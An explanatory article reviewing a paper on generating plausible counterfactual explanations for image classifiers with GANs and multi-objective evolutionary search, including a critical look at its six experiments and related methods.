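# Natalia Díaz-Rodríguez and coauthors on trustworthy counterfactual explanations

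## The paper and its place in the authors' work on explainable AI

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make the behaviour of AI models understandable to people. Much of this work concerns deep neural networks, whose many layers and millions of parameters make it hard to tell why a given input leads to a given output. *On generating trustworthy counterfactual explanations* (Del Ser, Barredo Arrieta et al., 2023) describes a way to explain networks that classify images or three-dimensional shapes. The method shows people realistic altered versions of an input that the network classifies differently from the original. The paper's six authors are Javier Del Ser, Alejandro Barredo Arrieta, Natalia Díaz-Rodríguez, Francisco Herrera, Anna Saranti and Andreas Holzinger. It appeared in *Information Sciences*, online in November 2023 and in the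 January 2024 volume.

### Counterfactual explanations

Suppose a bank's model turns down a loan application from someone who earns €28,000 a year. The bank could explain the refusal by saying that the model would have approved the same application with an income of €33,000. This is a counterfactual explanation, an altered version of an input that shows what would have had to differ for the model to give another output. It tells the applicant something about where the boundary between approval and refusal lies, but nothing about the model's internals.

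In *Exploring the Trade-off between Plausibility, Change Intensity and Adversarial Power*, the preprint that became the journal article, Del Ser, Barredo-Arrieta and colleagues (2022) review many earlier methods for finding such alterations. The simplest look for a nearby input that gets a different output. Nearness alone is a poor guide, because the nearest approved application might describe a 25-year-old with twenty years in the same job, and no such person exists. It might also depend on something the applicant cannot change, such as age, so some methods let the user forbid certain changes. Del Ser and his coauthors care most about what they call plausibility, or how likely the altered input is to occur among real ones.

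Images make the problem harder. A colour picture of 128 by 128 pixels consists of 49,152 numbers, and being told to raise some of them by a few points would mean nothing to a person. The explanation has to change something people can see and name. The preprint's running example is a classifier that sorts photographs of faces into male and female. The explanation starts from one photograph of a man, the anchor, and consists of several versions of his face that the classifier labels female. If all of these versions have blonde hair, the viewer has reason to suspect that the classifier relies on hair colour. The authors use the term "concept-based bias" for this kind of dependence on a nameable feature that should not determine the answer.

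A more familiar way to explain an image classifier is a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marks the parts of the picture that most affected the output. A heatmap could show that the hair mattered in the man's photograph, but not whether its colour, length or outline mattered, or what the classifier would have done with different hair. The popular heatmap tool Grad-CAM also needs access to the network's gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes, while the counterfactual method needs only the outputs of the audited model, the trained classifier it is meant to explain.

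The difference between a counterfactual and an adversarial example is subtler. Security researchers use the latter term for an input that someone has altered to make a model fail, often too slightly for anyone to notice. In the extreme case, the attacker changes a single pixel. Such an attack reveals a weakness, but the two pictures look the same to a person, who learns little from them about what the model has picked up on. In *Plausible Counterfactuals*, the first paper on the method, Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser (2020) instead wanted changes that a person could reasonably make without a computer program, such as dyeing their hair or putting on glasses.

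They still described the result as a "plausible attack" and called their images realistic adversarial examples, and they continue to use "adversarial power" for how strongly a counterfactual changes the audited model's output. The word "adversarial" can mislead here because it suggests that the classifier has made a mistake. If an attacker changes one pixel in a picture of a man, the picture still shows a man, so a new label is a mistake. But if the alteration gives him long hair and other features, the right label may no longer be obvious, and a new label need not be an error. A counterfactual explanation shows what the classifier responds to, but a person has to judge whether it should respond to that.

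### Generative adversarial networks

To alter a face realistically, the authors use a generative adversarial network (GAN), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. ("Adversarial" here refers to a contest between two networks, not to attacks on a classifier.) One network, the generator, makes synthetic images. The other, the discriminator, scores both real and synthetic images on how real they look. Training pushes the discriminator to score real images high and synthetic ones low, while it pushes the generator to produce images that score high. As each network improves, the other's task gets harder, and if training goes well, the generator learns to produce images that closely resemble real ones.

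Goodfellow's generator started from random noise, so it was no use for altering a particular photograph. Later designs used an encoder, which compresses an existing image into a short code, and a decoder, which redraws the image from that code. AttGAN, the system used in the face experiments, also gives the decoder an attribute vector, a list of numbers that control features such as hair colour, glasses or a moustache. Raising the number for blonde hair makes the decoder draw the same face with lighter hair.

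Once the GAN is trained, its generator turns a changed attribute vector into a counterfactual image, and its discriminator scores the image. The score is only a proxy for plausibility, because it depends on the kind of images the discriminator was trained on. The audited model classifies the finished images but is not used to train the GAN.

### From two authors to six

The work went through three published versions. Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser presented the first in July 2020 at the International Joint Conference on Neural Networks. Barredo-Arrieta worked at Tecnalia, a research centre in the Basque Country, and Del Ser at the University of the Basque Country. Their paper already had the main parts of the method: a GAN, an audited model that the method queries from outside, and a search that trades off plausibility, the size of the change and its effect on the output.

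The paper's experiments used a single task, classifying faces as male or female. The data came from a public collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs labelled for forty facial attributes, of which the authors used thirteen. The search kept adding blonde hair to men's faces to get the label "female", and kept darkening women's hair to get the label "male". The authors suspected that the cause was the training data, which contained many more blonde women than blonde men. So they removed the blonde women, retrained the classifier and repeated the search. The probability of "male" for a man's face now fell sharply even in versions without blonde hair. For a woman's face, changes to other attributes such as age now had more effect, although hair colour still seemed to have some influence.

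This second run is a good test because the authors changed the suspected cause and looked at whether the explanations changed with it. That is stronger evidence than a plausible story about one set of pictures. The test is also small, since they illustrate it with one man and one woman and compare the images by eye.

The next stage was part of Barredo Arrieta's doctorate, which Del Ser and Sergio Gil supervised. *On the Design, Implementation and Application of Novel Multi-disciplinary Techniques* (Barredo Arrieta, 2022), the thesis dated December 2021, has a chapter on the method and applies it to five classifiers. The thesis also lists a joint manuscript under review at another journal, *Knowledge-Based Systems*, with Barredo Arrieta as first author, Del Ser as second and Díaz-Rodríguez as third. Díaz-Rodríguez sat on the examining committee when Barredo Arrieta defended the thesis in January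 2022.

The preprint followed in May 2022. Del Ser now stood first in the list of authors, and Díaz-Rodríguez and Herrera, both of the University of Granada, and Holzinger, of the Medical University of Graz, had joined the original pair. Where the conference paper had one task, Del Ser and colleagues now reported six:

- two types of footwear, which the authors label "Shoe" and "NoShoe";
- male against female faces, as in 2020;
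- the thousand categories of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, which was the one task not yet in the thesis;
- chairs against Xbox consoles, as three-dimensional shapes;
- cathedrals against offices;
- handwritten digits.

Saranti joined for the journal version, and Holzinger replaced Del Ser as corresponding author. Del Ser, Barredo-Arrieta and colleagues (2024), in *On generating trustworthy counterfactual explanations*, kept the three objectives and the count of six tasks but presented them differently. The new title refers to trustworthy explanations instead of a trade-off. The new abstract opens with ChatGPT, which did not exist when the preprint appeared, and refers to counterfactual instances instead of "adversarial instances". The authors also changed their claim that counterfactuals can achieve trustworthiness to a claim that they can achieve trust, which is a person's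 attitude to a system rather than whether the system deserves it. They added a limit on scope, recommending the approach for settings where someone has already annotated the data with attributes or concepts.

Díaz-Rodríguez is the third author of the preprint and of the article, but she had no part in the 2020 paper, where the core of the method first appeared, so it would be wrong to call it her method. Her coauthors Del Ser and Herrera also worked without her on a later study of counterfactuals, *Overlap Number of Balls Model-Agnostic CounterFactuals (ONB-MACF)* (Pascual-Triana, Fernández and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a different technique.

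### Explanations for a particular audience

The question of whom an explanation is for also connects the paper to her wider work. She had addressed it with three of her later coauthors in a long survey of the field, which appeared as a preprint in 2019 and in the journal *Information Fusion* in 2020. In that survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) sorted some 400 publications and found no agreement on what "explainable" meant. They started from the definition David Gunning wrote for DARPA, the US defence research agency. It describes XAI as a set of techniques that let people understand, appropriately trust and manage AI systems. They objected that this leaves out other reasons to want an explanation, including fairness and the search for causes.

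They then went back to the dictionary, which defines an explanation as the details or reasons that someone gives to make a thing clear. Different people need different details, and what is clear to one may be obscure to another. They therefore defined an explainable AI as one that, *given an audience*, "produces details or reasons to make its functioning clear or easy to understand".

The phrase about the audience makes clarity depend on who receives the explanation, so nobody can establish that a method explains without finding out whether the intended people understood. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues wrote that it is hard to measure objectively whether a person has understood something, and they left the search for good general measures as an open problem.

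In the counterfactual preprint, Del Ser and colleagues apply the idea to their own method. They complain that most techniques suit people who know a model's inner workings and do little for the experts who use the model to make decisions. They think counterfactuals are the explanations that best fit how people approach anything unfamiliar, and they cite psychological research on how people think about what might have been. That research is about human thought in general, so it makes counterfactuals a reasonable choice but doesn't show that these particular images help anyone.

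They have two audiences in mind, developers and final users, and sketch three uses:

- A developer of biometric authentication could look for believable inputs that break the system, which a test with invisible perturbations would miss.
- A materials scientist could discard impossible composites before trying to make them.
- A designer could ask for variants of an existing product.

All three are hypothetical, and none of the six experiments tries them out.

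Two other projects from the same period also aim to explain AI to laypeople, but use a different method. X-NeSyL, which Díaz-Rodríguez led and published in 2022 with Herrera and others, combines a neural network with a knowledge graph, a map of concepts and their relations drawn up by experts. The test case was identifying the architectural style of monuments. The network finds elements such as a type of arch, and the graph records which elements belong to which style, so the explanation can use terms an art historian would use. Greybox XAI, also from 2022, by Adrien Bennetot with Del Ser, Díaz-Rodríguez and others, uses a neural network to recognise the parts of an object and a simple, readable model to classify the object from those parts. Both build the explanation into the system, whereas the counterfactual method examines a finished classifier from outside. All three favour explanations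 based on features people can name, and so need someone to supply those names first.

*A Practical Tutorial on Explainable AI Techniques*, which Bennetot, Díaz-Rodríguez and others published in 2024, is for developers with a background in computer science. It pairs its descriptions of methods with Python notebooks that they can run and adapt. It contributes to the idea of suiting the user in a practical way, by describing what each technique requires and what practitioners can expect to learn from it.

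Díaz-Rodríguez, Del Ser and colleagues (2023), in *Connecting the Dots in Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, set explanation within a larger scheme that they take from the European Commission's expert group on AI. A trustworthy system has to be lawful, ethical and robust, and seven requirements spell this out:

- human agency and oversight;
- technical robustness and safety;
- respect for privacy, with sound governance of data;
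- transparency;
- fairness, together with diversity and non-discrimination;
- the wellbeing of society and the environment;
- accountability.

Explainability falls under transparency, along with traceability (records of how people built and used the system) and communication. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues repeat the 2020 definition there and conclude from it that whoever explains a system should adapt the explanation to the knowledge and abilities of its audience, whether regulators, researchers or members of the public. They mention counterfactuals as one of several formats, and they say that natural language and systems like X-NeSyL make explanations intelligible to non-experts.

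Under this scheme, a counterfactual that shows a classifier depends on hair colour helps with transparency, and can also help with fairness because it gives an auditor a specific fault to correct. The other requirements need other evidence, since a classifier could have clear and realistic counterfactuals and still leak personal data from its training set.

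## How the method searches for plausible counterfactuals

Del Ser and colleagues build the method from four parts: the audited model, a GAN, an attribute classifier that estimates which features a picture shows, and a search algorithm that decides which features to change. The attribute classifier is needed only during the GAN's training, so explaining a photograph requires only the other three parts.

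### One face through the system

Take a photograph of a man with short black hair, which the audited model labels male. The GAN's encoder turns it into a code, and the man's attribute vector, $\mathbf{a}$, has a 1 for black hair and a 0 for blonde hair, glasses and whatever else he lacks. The search algorithm proposes a list of changes, $\boldsymbol{\delta}$, with one number for each attribute. The decoder then redraws the man from the old code and a new vector:

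$$\mathbf{b} = \mathbf{a} + \boldsymbol{\delta}$$

Suppose $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ lowers black hair by 0.3, raises blonde hair by 0.4 and changes nothing else. AttGAN's training data mark each attribute as either present or absent, but its decoder also accepts values in between, so it should draw the same man with somewhat lighter hair. The new picture goes to the discriminator, which scores how real it looks, and to the audited model, which returns its probabilities for male and female.

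The search adjusts only this short list of numbers (thirteen in the 2020 version), not the pixels themselves. Each number has a name, so a person can read the edit from the list as well as see it in the image.

### How the GAN learns to edit

No training set shows the same man with every combination of hair, glasses and age, so the GAN can't learn editing by copying examples. He, Zuo and colleagues (2017), in *AttGAN*, got around this by training the encoder and decoder on three losses together, a loss being a number that training pushes down. Del Ser and colleagues take over the same sum, in which the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance:

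$$\lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{rec} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{att} + \mathcal{L}_{adv}$$

- **Reconstruction loss**, $\mathcal{L}_{rec}$. The decoder redraws the photograph with its own attributes, and the loss adds up the absolute differences between the pixels of the two pictures. This teaches the network to keep the face, lighting and background.
- **Attribute loss**, $\mathcal{L}_{att}$. The decoder draws the face with other attributes, and the attribute classifier estimates which ones the result shows. The loss is the cross-entropy between the request and the estimate. If the request was for glasses and the classifier gives them a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 0.11, but at 0.1 it is 2.3.
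- **Adversarial loss**, $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$. This is minus the discriminator's average score for the altered faces, so it falls as they look more real.

The attribute classifier itself trains on real photographs with known attributes.

The formula Del Ser and colleagues give for the reconstruction loss contains an error. It compares the photograph with the *altered* face, which would penalise the GAN for making the edits it is supposed to make. The correct comparison, used by He and colleagues, is with the unaltered redrawing. The error probably did not affect the experiments, because they used GANs that other researchers had already trained.

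The audited model appears in none of these losses. Del Ser and colleagues left it out so that they could audit a model with as little access to it as possible, and so that the discriminator would check only whether a picture could be real, whatever task the audited model performs. The separation also helps because a generator trained against the audited model could learn to exploit that model's quirks, making it hard to tell whether a changed label came from the edit or from that training. Del Ser and colleagues also trained each audited classifier on pictures that the corresponding GAN had not seen.

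The method does need the model's probabilities, though, not just its labels. An edit that lowers the probability of "male" from 0.95 to 0.55 is progress but doesn't change the label, so labels alone couldn't guide the search.

### Three numbers to make small

The search gives every altered face three scores, and lower is better on each.

The implausibility score, $f_{gan}$, is the discriminator's score for the original photograph minus its score for the altered one. If the original scores 0.8 and the altered photograph scores 0.6, $f_{gan}$ is 0.2. The score is negative when the discriminator rates the altered photograph as more realistic than the original.

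The score for failure to change the output, $f_{adv}$, is less clear. Del Ser and colleagues describe it as the probability that the counterfactual does *not* confuse the audited model, but in the same sentence they define it as a negative cross-entropy, which is a different number. On the most natural reading, the cross-entropy refers to the original label, so its negative is the logarithm of the probability that the model still gives to "male". A probability of 0.9 becomes −0.11 and a probability of 0.1 becomes −2.3. Both versions rank faces in the same order, but the gaps between scores differ, which affects how the search spreads out its results.

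The change intensity, $f_{att}$, is the length of $\boldsymbol{\delta}$:

$$f_{att} = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2 + \dots + \delta_N^2}$$

For the man with lighter hair, this is $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.5$. The formula favours many small changes over one large one. Thirteen changes of 0.1 have a length of only 0.36, yet "his hair is half blonde" is a much better explanation than thirteen faint edits. The formula also treats a half-strength change to glasses as equal to a half-strength change to age, however much each alters the picture. Del Ser and colleagues say a measure of similarity between the two pictures could replace the formula.

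The preprint's account of plausibility is also unclear in places. It calls $f_{gan}$ a Wasserstein distance, but that is a distance between two whole distributions of pictures, not between two scores. A later passage gives the aim as maximising this distance between real and fake examples, which, taken literally, would reward unrealistic faces. The graphs count a face as plausible when $1 - f_{gan}$ is at least 0.5. However, the type of discriminator that He and colleagues chose gives scores with no fixed range, so a cut-off at 0.5 only makes sense if the scores were rescaled, and the preprint doesn't describe any rescaling. The direction of the score is clear enough from the rest of the text, but the cut-off deserves little weight.

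### Why the answer is a set

The three scores pull against each other. Drastic edits are more likely to change the label, but they are also more likely to look fake. Here is an invented example with three altered versions of the man's face, all scored from 0 to 1:

| Face | $f_{gan}$ | $f_{adv}$ | $f_{att}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

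There is no reason to keep C, because face A is more plausible, stays closer to the original, and changes the audited model's output just as much. In optimisation terms, A dominates C, meaning that it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. B also dominates C. But A and B don't dominate each other, since A is more plausible and closer to the original while B changes the output far more. A and B therefore form the Pareto front, the set of solutions that cannot improve on one score without getting worse on another.

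A simpler method would add up the scores and return the face with the lowest total. With equal weights that is B, at 1.0 against 1.1 for A. If plausibility counts double, it is A, at 1.3 against 1.4 for B. Someone has to choose the weights before seeing any faces, and Dandl, Molnar and colleagues (2020) objected to weighted sums because the objectives are hard to balance in advance. Returning a set of faces instead lets users choose after seeing them. A developer looking for weaknesses might start with B, while someone who wants to know how the model treats ordinary variation might prefer A. The set also shows which edits recur, and finding lighter hair in most of the faces that change the label is more informative than finding it in one.

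Not everything on the front is a counterfactual, however, because the objectives don't require the label to change. If $f_{adv}$ is a probability, the model still assigns face A a 0.6 probability of being "male". The original attributes are always on the front, since any edit would be a larger change. Pascual-Triana and colleagues call cases like A semifactuals and count them as explanations too, since they show which edits leave the label unchanged. But a user who wants a different label has to check that it changed.

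### The evolutionary search

To find the front, Del Ser and colleagues use NSGA-II, a widely used genetic algorithm from 2002. It starts with 100 random versions of $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ and repeats the same cycle for 50 generations:

1. It makes 100 new candidates by combining pairs of old ones and then mutating them. Each number in a candidate has a 1 in $N$ chance of mutating, where $N$ is the length of the list, so on average one attribute per candidate gets a random nudge.
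2. The decoder draws each new candidate, and the algorithm collects its three scores.
3. The algorithm ranks old and new candidates together. Those that no other candidate dominates come first, then those that only the first group dominates, and so on.
4. It keeps the best 100. Where it has to choose between candidates of the same rank, it prefers those with few close neighbours, so that the survivors cover the range of trade-offs.

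That comes to about 5,000 evaluations per photograph. No step in the cycle needs gradients, so the audited model can stay a black box. But the result only approximates the true front, and a second run may give somewhat different faces.

For faces, the search may be more elaborate than necessary, because thirteen on-or-off attributes allow 8,192 combinations and a computer could try them all. The evolutionary approach makes more sense for in-between values and for GANs with more inputs, such as the one for three-dimensional shapes, whose code has 200 numbers. The choice of NSGA-II is also open to question. Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser had compared it with two other algorithms on five test images and found that one of those, a particle-swarm method, did best. The preprint uses NSGA-II without repeating the comparison.

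There is also no stated limit on $\boldsymbol{\delta}$. The formula allows any real numbers, although the attributes run from 0 to 1, and a value of 3 for blonde hair would be outside the range the decoder was trained on. Any working program must set some limits, if only to draw its random starting points. *Semantic Image Attack for Visual Model Diagnosis* (2023), which also uses AttGAN to probe a classifier, explicitly keeps every altered attribute between 0 and 1 so that the vector stays valid.

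### What the design depends on

The method needs a GAN that can already generate the right kind of picture, and editing named attributes requires training data with those attributes labelled. Of the six GANs in the preprint, only AttGAN has an editable list of facial features. StyleGAN2, which generates the cathedrals and offices, has no attribute inputs. With a GAN like that, the search has to adjust numbers that have no agreed meaning, and a person has to work out from the pictures what changed.

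Even an edit to a named attribute may change other features. An earlier face editor described by He and colleagues always turned a man into a woman when it added blond hair, because most of the blond people in the training set were women. This is a serious problem for an audit. If the classifier labels the edited face "female", it may be relying on hair colour, or the generator may have softened the man's jaw while lightening his hair. AttGAN's attribute loss discourages such unrequested changes but doesn't guarantee their absence. In Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser's retraining test, the counterfactuals shifted although the GAN stayed the same, so the generator can't have been the only cause.

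The editable attributes in Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser's paper include gender, and they don't mention holding it fixed. If the search can change it, the easiest way to make a gender classifier output "female" is to have the GAN generate an image of a woman. The classifier would then be right, and the counterfactual would reveal no fault in it. Holding that one attribute fixed would solve the problem.

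The plausibility score is also limited because the discriminator learns to separate real pictures from the generator's, not to estimate how common a picture is. If training went perfectly, the generator's pictures would have the same distribution as real ones and no discriminator could do better than chance, so its scores would carry no information about plausibility. In practice, training falls short of this, and the scores partly reflect artifacts of the generator that a person might not notice.

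They also reflect gaps in the data. Men with long blonde hair exist, but if a collection has few of them, the discriminator may score them as unlikely, even though those are the faces an auditor would most want to see. Some ordinary edits are difficult for the generator, and *Semantic Image Attack for Visual Model Diagnosis* gives the example of making a long-haired person bald. The opposite error is also possible. When Del Ser and colleagues added partly erased digits to a training set, shapes that no longer looked like digits came out as plausible.

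### Other ways to generate counterfactuals

Dandl and colleagues also treated counterfactuals as a problem with several objectives. They proposed their method, MOC, in the spring of 2020, a few months before the conference paper on faces. Like the group's method, MOC uses a version of NSGA-II and returns a set of counterfactuals, but it works on tabular data such as loan applications. It has a separate objective for the number of features that change, so it favors simple explanations that $f_{att}$ does not favor. It also lets the user lock features that must not change, as needed in the gender example.

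*counterfactuals* (2023), which describes a software package that includes MOC, adds that MOC spreads its results across the features as well as the scores. Standard NSGA-II spreads them only across the scores, so the pictures on its front can look much alike even when their scores are well spread.

MOC's weak point is plausibility, which it measures by the distance to the nearest real examples, by default just one. Dandl, Blesch and colleagues (2024) point out in *COUNTARFACTUALS* that a counterfactual can then score well where there is hardly any data. They replace the measure with a model built from decision trees, which estimates how dense the data are at any point. They consider GANs well suited to images but less so to tables, so the tree-based and GAN-based methods mostly complement each other.

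ONB-MACF, a later method for tabular data by Pascual-Triana, Del Ser, Herrera and colleagues, covers the dataset with "balls", each containing only examples that the audited model puts in one class. To explain a case, the method finds the nearest suitable ball of another class. It then searches along the straight line from the case to that ball's centre, starting where the two balls' regions meet, until the label changes. The method needs the dataset, a distance measure and the model's predictions, but no generator or evolutionary search, and it gives the same answer every time. It allows fixed features to change only if it finds no other solution.

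On eight datasets, ONB-MACF averaged 0.868 over eight measures, ahead of ten rival methods or variants. The next best, NICE, averaged 0.808. NICE was slightly better on all three measures of closeness to the original, while ONB-MACF's lead came mainly from plausibility and respecting fixed features. The ranking depends on weighting all eight measures equally, and a Pareto front avoids that kind of weighting.

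For images, researchers have since turned to other generators, such as diffusion models, which learn to produce a picture by removing noise step by step. Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues say in *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows* (2026) that diffusion methods achieve strong results but require more computation. Their own method, PLACE, uses a normalizing flow, a network whose steps are all reversible. It can therefore calculate exactly how probable a given code is, which addresses the complaint that a discriminator's score is not a probability.

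PLACE also has drawbacks. It follows gradients through the classifier, so it can't audit a model from its outputs alone. It also goes back to a weighted sum, whose weights need careful balancing. Lenkiewicz and colleagues set the weight for changing the decision at 1,000 for faces and 10 for handwritten digits. They didn't compare PLACE with the GAN method of Del Ser and his coauthors.

An exact probability also doesn't guarantee a realistic picture. Lenkiewicz and colleagues tested three methods for changing whether a classifier labels a face as smiling. REVISE, an older method, produced the faces with the highest probability under the flow, but it did by far the worst on a standard measure of image realism. It scored 443, compared with 124 for PLACE, where lower is better.

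## What the six experiments found

In the preprint, Del Ser and colleagues ran the method on six classification tasks to answer three questions:

1. Does the search for counterfactuals involve several competing objectives?
2. Do the counterfactuals agree with common sense about the task and the data?
3. Are they useful for anything besides explaining the model?

Each task had its own GAN and audited classifier. For each task, the authors picked one random test image as the anchor, ran the evolutionary search, and discussed a few of the resulting pictures.

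| Task | GAN | Data | Examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe or other footwear | BicycleGAN | Edges2Shoes | 300 | 94% |
| Male or female face | AttGAN | CelebA | 900 | 98% |
| 1,000 categories of photograph | BigGAN | ImageNet | 1,281,167 | 75% |
| Chair or Xbox, in 3D | ShapeHDGAN | ShapeNet | 600 | 96% |
| Cathedral or office | StyleGAN2 | LSUN | 540 | 98% |
| Handwritten digit | Conditional GAN | MNIST | 9,000 | 96% |

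Del Ser and colleagues measured accuracy on a fifth of each dataset, which they held out of training. For the shoes that is only 60 pictures, so 94% means about four mistakes. They argue that with classifiers this accurate, a changed label is due to the method and not to a bad classifier. But high accuracy doesn't rule out the kind of fault the method is supposed to find. A classifier that relies on blonde hair could still do well on the held-out pictures, because they come from the same collection as the training pictures.

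The ImageNet classifier is the least well documented of the six. The preprint calls it ResNet-50 in one place and ResNet18 in another, but these networks have different depths. It also seems to be an exception to the authors' rule that a classifier must not learn from the GAN's training images, since BigGAN's developers also trained it on ImageNet.

### The face classifier

The anchor in the face experiment is a photograph of the actor Viggo Mortensen from CelebA, the celebrity collection that Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser used in 2020. The search found faces that balanced plausibility against the effect on the label, and against the size of the edit, in many different ways. Some small edits hardly affected the classifier's output. Others changed it drastically, but most of those scored badly on plausibility.

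No face combined a large edit (a change intensity above 0.5) with a small effect on the label. Del Ser and colleagues suggest that a large edit to the attribute vector is always enough to mislead this classifier. However, the gap may instead come from the search, which would discard most heavily edited faces that have little effect on the label. If an edited face leaves the classifier's output the same, the original photograph dominates it unless the edited face is more plausible.

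In the thesis version of the experiment, Barredo Arrieta notes that all the altered faces scored below 0.5 for plausibility, so none was plausible by the authors' own criterion. The preprint reports the same amount of data and the same accuracy for this classifier but omits the remark. The cut-off is doubtful, so the scores don't prove that the faces looked fake, but "plausible" here can only mean more plausible than the other faces on the front.

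Most of the faces had blonde hair, glasses or a smile, alone or in combination. Long blonde hair was associated with the strongest shifts towards "female", while glasses and smiles were associated with higher plausibility. Brightness also mattered, and each face appears twice in the paper, once as the GAN generated it and once with the contrast adjusted.

To explain the pattern, Del Ser and colleagues counted how often glasses, blonde hair and a smile occur among the men and women in the training data. Glasses are more common among men, but most people with all three attributes are women. The researchers conclude that this is why the versions of Mortensen that keep the glasses and turn him into a woman also have blonde hair and an open smile.

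The counts show only that the classifier could have learned to associate blonde hair with women. The better evidence is still the 2020 retraining without blonde women. Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser also reported seeing the hair pattern in many test images. But they tested a different classifier, with five convolutional layers (layers that scan a picture for local patterns) and a training set of about 182,000 faces. The classifier in the preprint has two such layers and was trained on 900 faces, and the authors didn't repeat the retraining with it. The counts may not even describe those 900 faces, because the axis of the chart in the thesis runs to 10,000.

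Glasses and smiles are weaker evidence of bias than hair. If they mainly make the counterfactuals more plausible, they may appear because of the discriminator and have little to do with the classifier. The 2020 paper's thirteen editable attributes include an open mouth and hair colour, but not a smile or hair length. If the preprint used the same list, the smile and the long hair were side effects of other edits, and the classifier may have responded to them rather than to the blonde colour.

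### Shoes, a crab, a chair and a cathedral

The footwear experiment began with a man's shoe. The authors show eight of the 100 solutions, all with the same shape as the original but brighter, more uniform colours. They conclude that the classifier is very sensitive to colour, and that shape matters so much for the task that the search had to preserve it to keep the pictures plausible.

The conclusion about colour is reasonable, but the constant shape has a simpler explanation. With this dataset, BicycleGAN turns line drawings of shoes into photographs. The drawing fixes the outline, and the numbers the search can adjust mostly control colour and texture. If so, the search could not have changed the shape much, whatever the classifier relied on.

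Del Ser and colleagues support their interpretation with the average brightness of the training pictures. Shoes had a typical shape and orientation, and pictures in both classes were darker in the middle than in the background. But because both classes share the dark middle, it can't explain why brightening a shoe changes its label.

For ImageNet, the authors tried the much harder task of making a picture of a fiddler crab that the classifier would label as pyjamas. No picture on the front both changed the output strongly and was clearly plausible. The more plausible ones kept traces of the crab, such as its legs, and took their colours from pyjamas. In the least plausible ones, the only link to pyjamas was patches of green, blue and light brown.

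Del Ser and colleagues consider this result unsurprising because the two classes are so different. It is reassuring that the method didn't give a high score to a crab with the colours of pyjamas. Still, BigGAN can generate images of a requested ImageNet category, so it could presumably have produced realistic pyjamas if the search had been free to change the category. The preprint doesn't specify which of BigGAN's inputs the search adjusted. The failure could therefore be due to the distance between the classes, a restriction on the search, or a search that stopped too early. Testing a second target, such as another species of crab, would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

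The chair experiment used voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. Versions of the chair with a denser middle pushed the classifier towards "Xbox". The authors admit that it is hard to see from the shapes why this works, so they used Grad-CAM++, a refinement of the Grad-CAM heatmap tool. The heatmaps were strongest on the chair's upright rectangular back, which makes some sense because an Xbox has a similar shape.

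This is the only experiment in which the authors check one explanation method against another, and the two roughly agree. They also suggest that the classifier is prone to error because the dataset scales every object to the same size, so a chair is no bigger than a games console. That is a good guess, but the heatmaps don't test it. To do that, the authors would have had to train another classifier on shapes that kept their real sizes.

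In the cathedral experiment, the altered pictures had a washed-out, almost white background. None of the cathedrals in the training data stood under a completely overcast sky, so Del Ser and colleagues suspect that the classifier never learned that a cathedral can have a white sky behind it. The solutions also varied less in their effect on the label than in the earlier experiments. They attribute this to the large structural differences between cathedrals and offices, which changing the background can't remove.

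Díaz-Rodríguez and coauthors describe the other changes to the building as minor. The similarity scores in Barredo Arrieta's thesis make this questionable. The scores come from a standard measure on which two identical pictures score 1. The eight altered cathedrals scored between 0.70 and 0.93 against one another, but only about 0.23 against the original. Part of the difference must come from the white background, because the measure also depends on brightness and contrast. But StyleGAN2 has no encoder of its own for reproducing a given photograph, so it may have redrawn much of the cathedral before the search changed anything. In that case it is hard to know how much of the classifier's response was due to the sky.

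### Digits with missing parts

MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits. Starting from a 4, with an 8 as the nearest example of another class, the search mostly produced digits with parts missing. Del Ser and colleagues thought this came from a gap in the data, since nearly all MNIST digits are complete and the classifier had seen hardly any broken ones.

They tested the idea by adding a new class, digits of every kind with a part erased, and rerunning the experiment. The classifier now had a correct label for a broken digit, so it should have been harder for the search to change the label just by deleting a stroke. The new counterfactuals counted as plausible under the enlarged dataset, but they no longer looked like digits to a person.

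Díaz-Rodríguez and coauthors take this as confirmation that the first set of pictures had exploited the missing data. They add that their method can show which aspect of an image, such as colour or shape, to focus on when making a classifier more robust. They didn't measure robustness, though, which they could have done simply by comparing how the classifier handled damaged digits before and after the change.

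When the data include damaged digits, as in the rerun, a shape that isn't a digit can resemble them closely enough to count as plausible. That is consistent with how the measure is defined, but a squiggle that is neither a 4 nor an 8 does little to explain why the classifier confuses the two. Plausibility in this sense is a good guide to whether people will understand a picture only if they can understand every picture in the dataset.

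### How well the results answer the questions

Del Ser and colleagues answer yes to all three questions. The journal abstract makes much the same claims, with "consistency" with human knowledge in place of the preprint's "general logic".

The answer to the first question is partly true by construction. Changing the classifier's output always requires some edit, so adversarial power and change intensity conflict in every task. Whether plausibility conflicts with either is an empirical question, and the crab is the clearest case where it does. This is a good reason to track plausibility separately, but it doesn't establish that users are better off with a hundred pictures than with one well-chosen one.

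The authors answer "Definitely" when asking whether the counterfactuals agree with common sense. But they judged this themselves by looking at the pictures, without recruiting participants or setting out in advance what would count as a failure. People can easily find a sensible story for a result after seeing it, and the authors found one for brighter shoes, a thicker chair and a whiter sky.

Agreement with common sense may also be the wrong goal. *ECCCos from the Black Box*, a post about a 2024 paper on a rival method, argues that counterfactuals should faithfully explain the model's behaviour, not just please us. If a classifier has learned a strange rule, an accurate explanation ought to look strange. The paper's method tries to get both faithfulness and plausibility from the audited model itself, without a separate generator whose learned patterns could be confused with the classifier's.

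The third question is about uses beyond explanation, and the main claim is that counterfactuals can expose biases in the training data. The hair-colour finding supports this well because of the retraining in 2020. The other findings are mostly hypotheses that the authors could have tested in the same way, for instance by adding images of cathedrals under overcast skies and retraining the classifier. These hypotheses are still useful because a developer would otherwise have no reason to check the skies.

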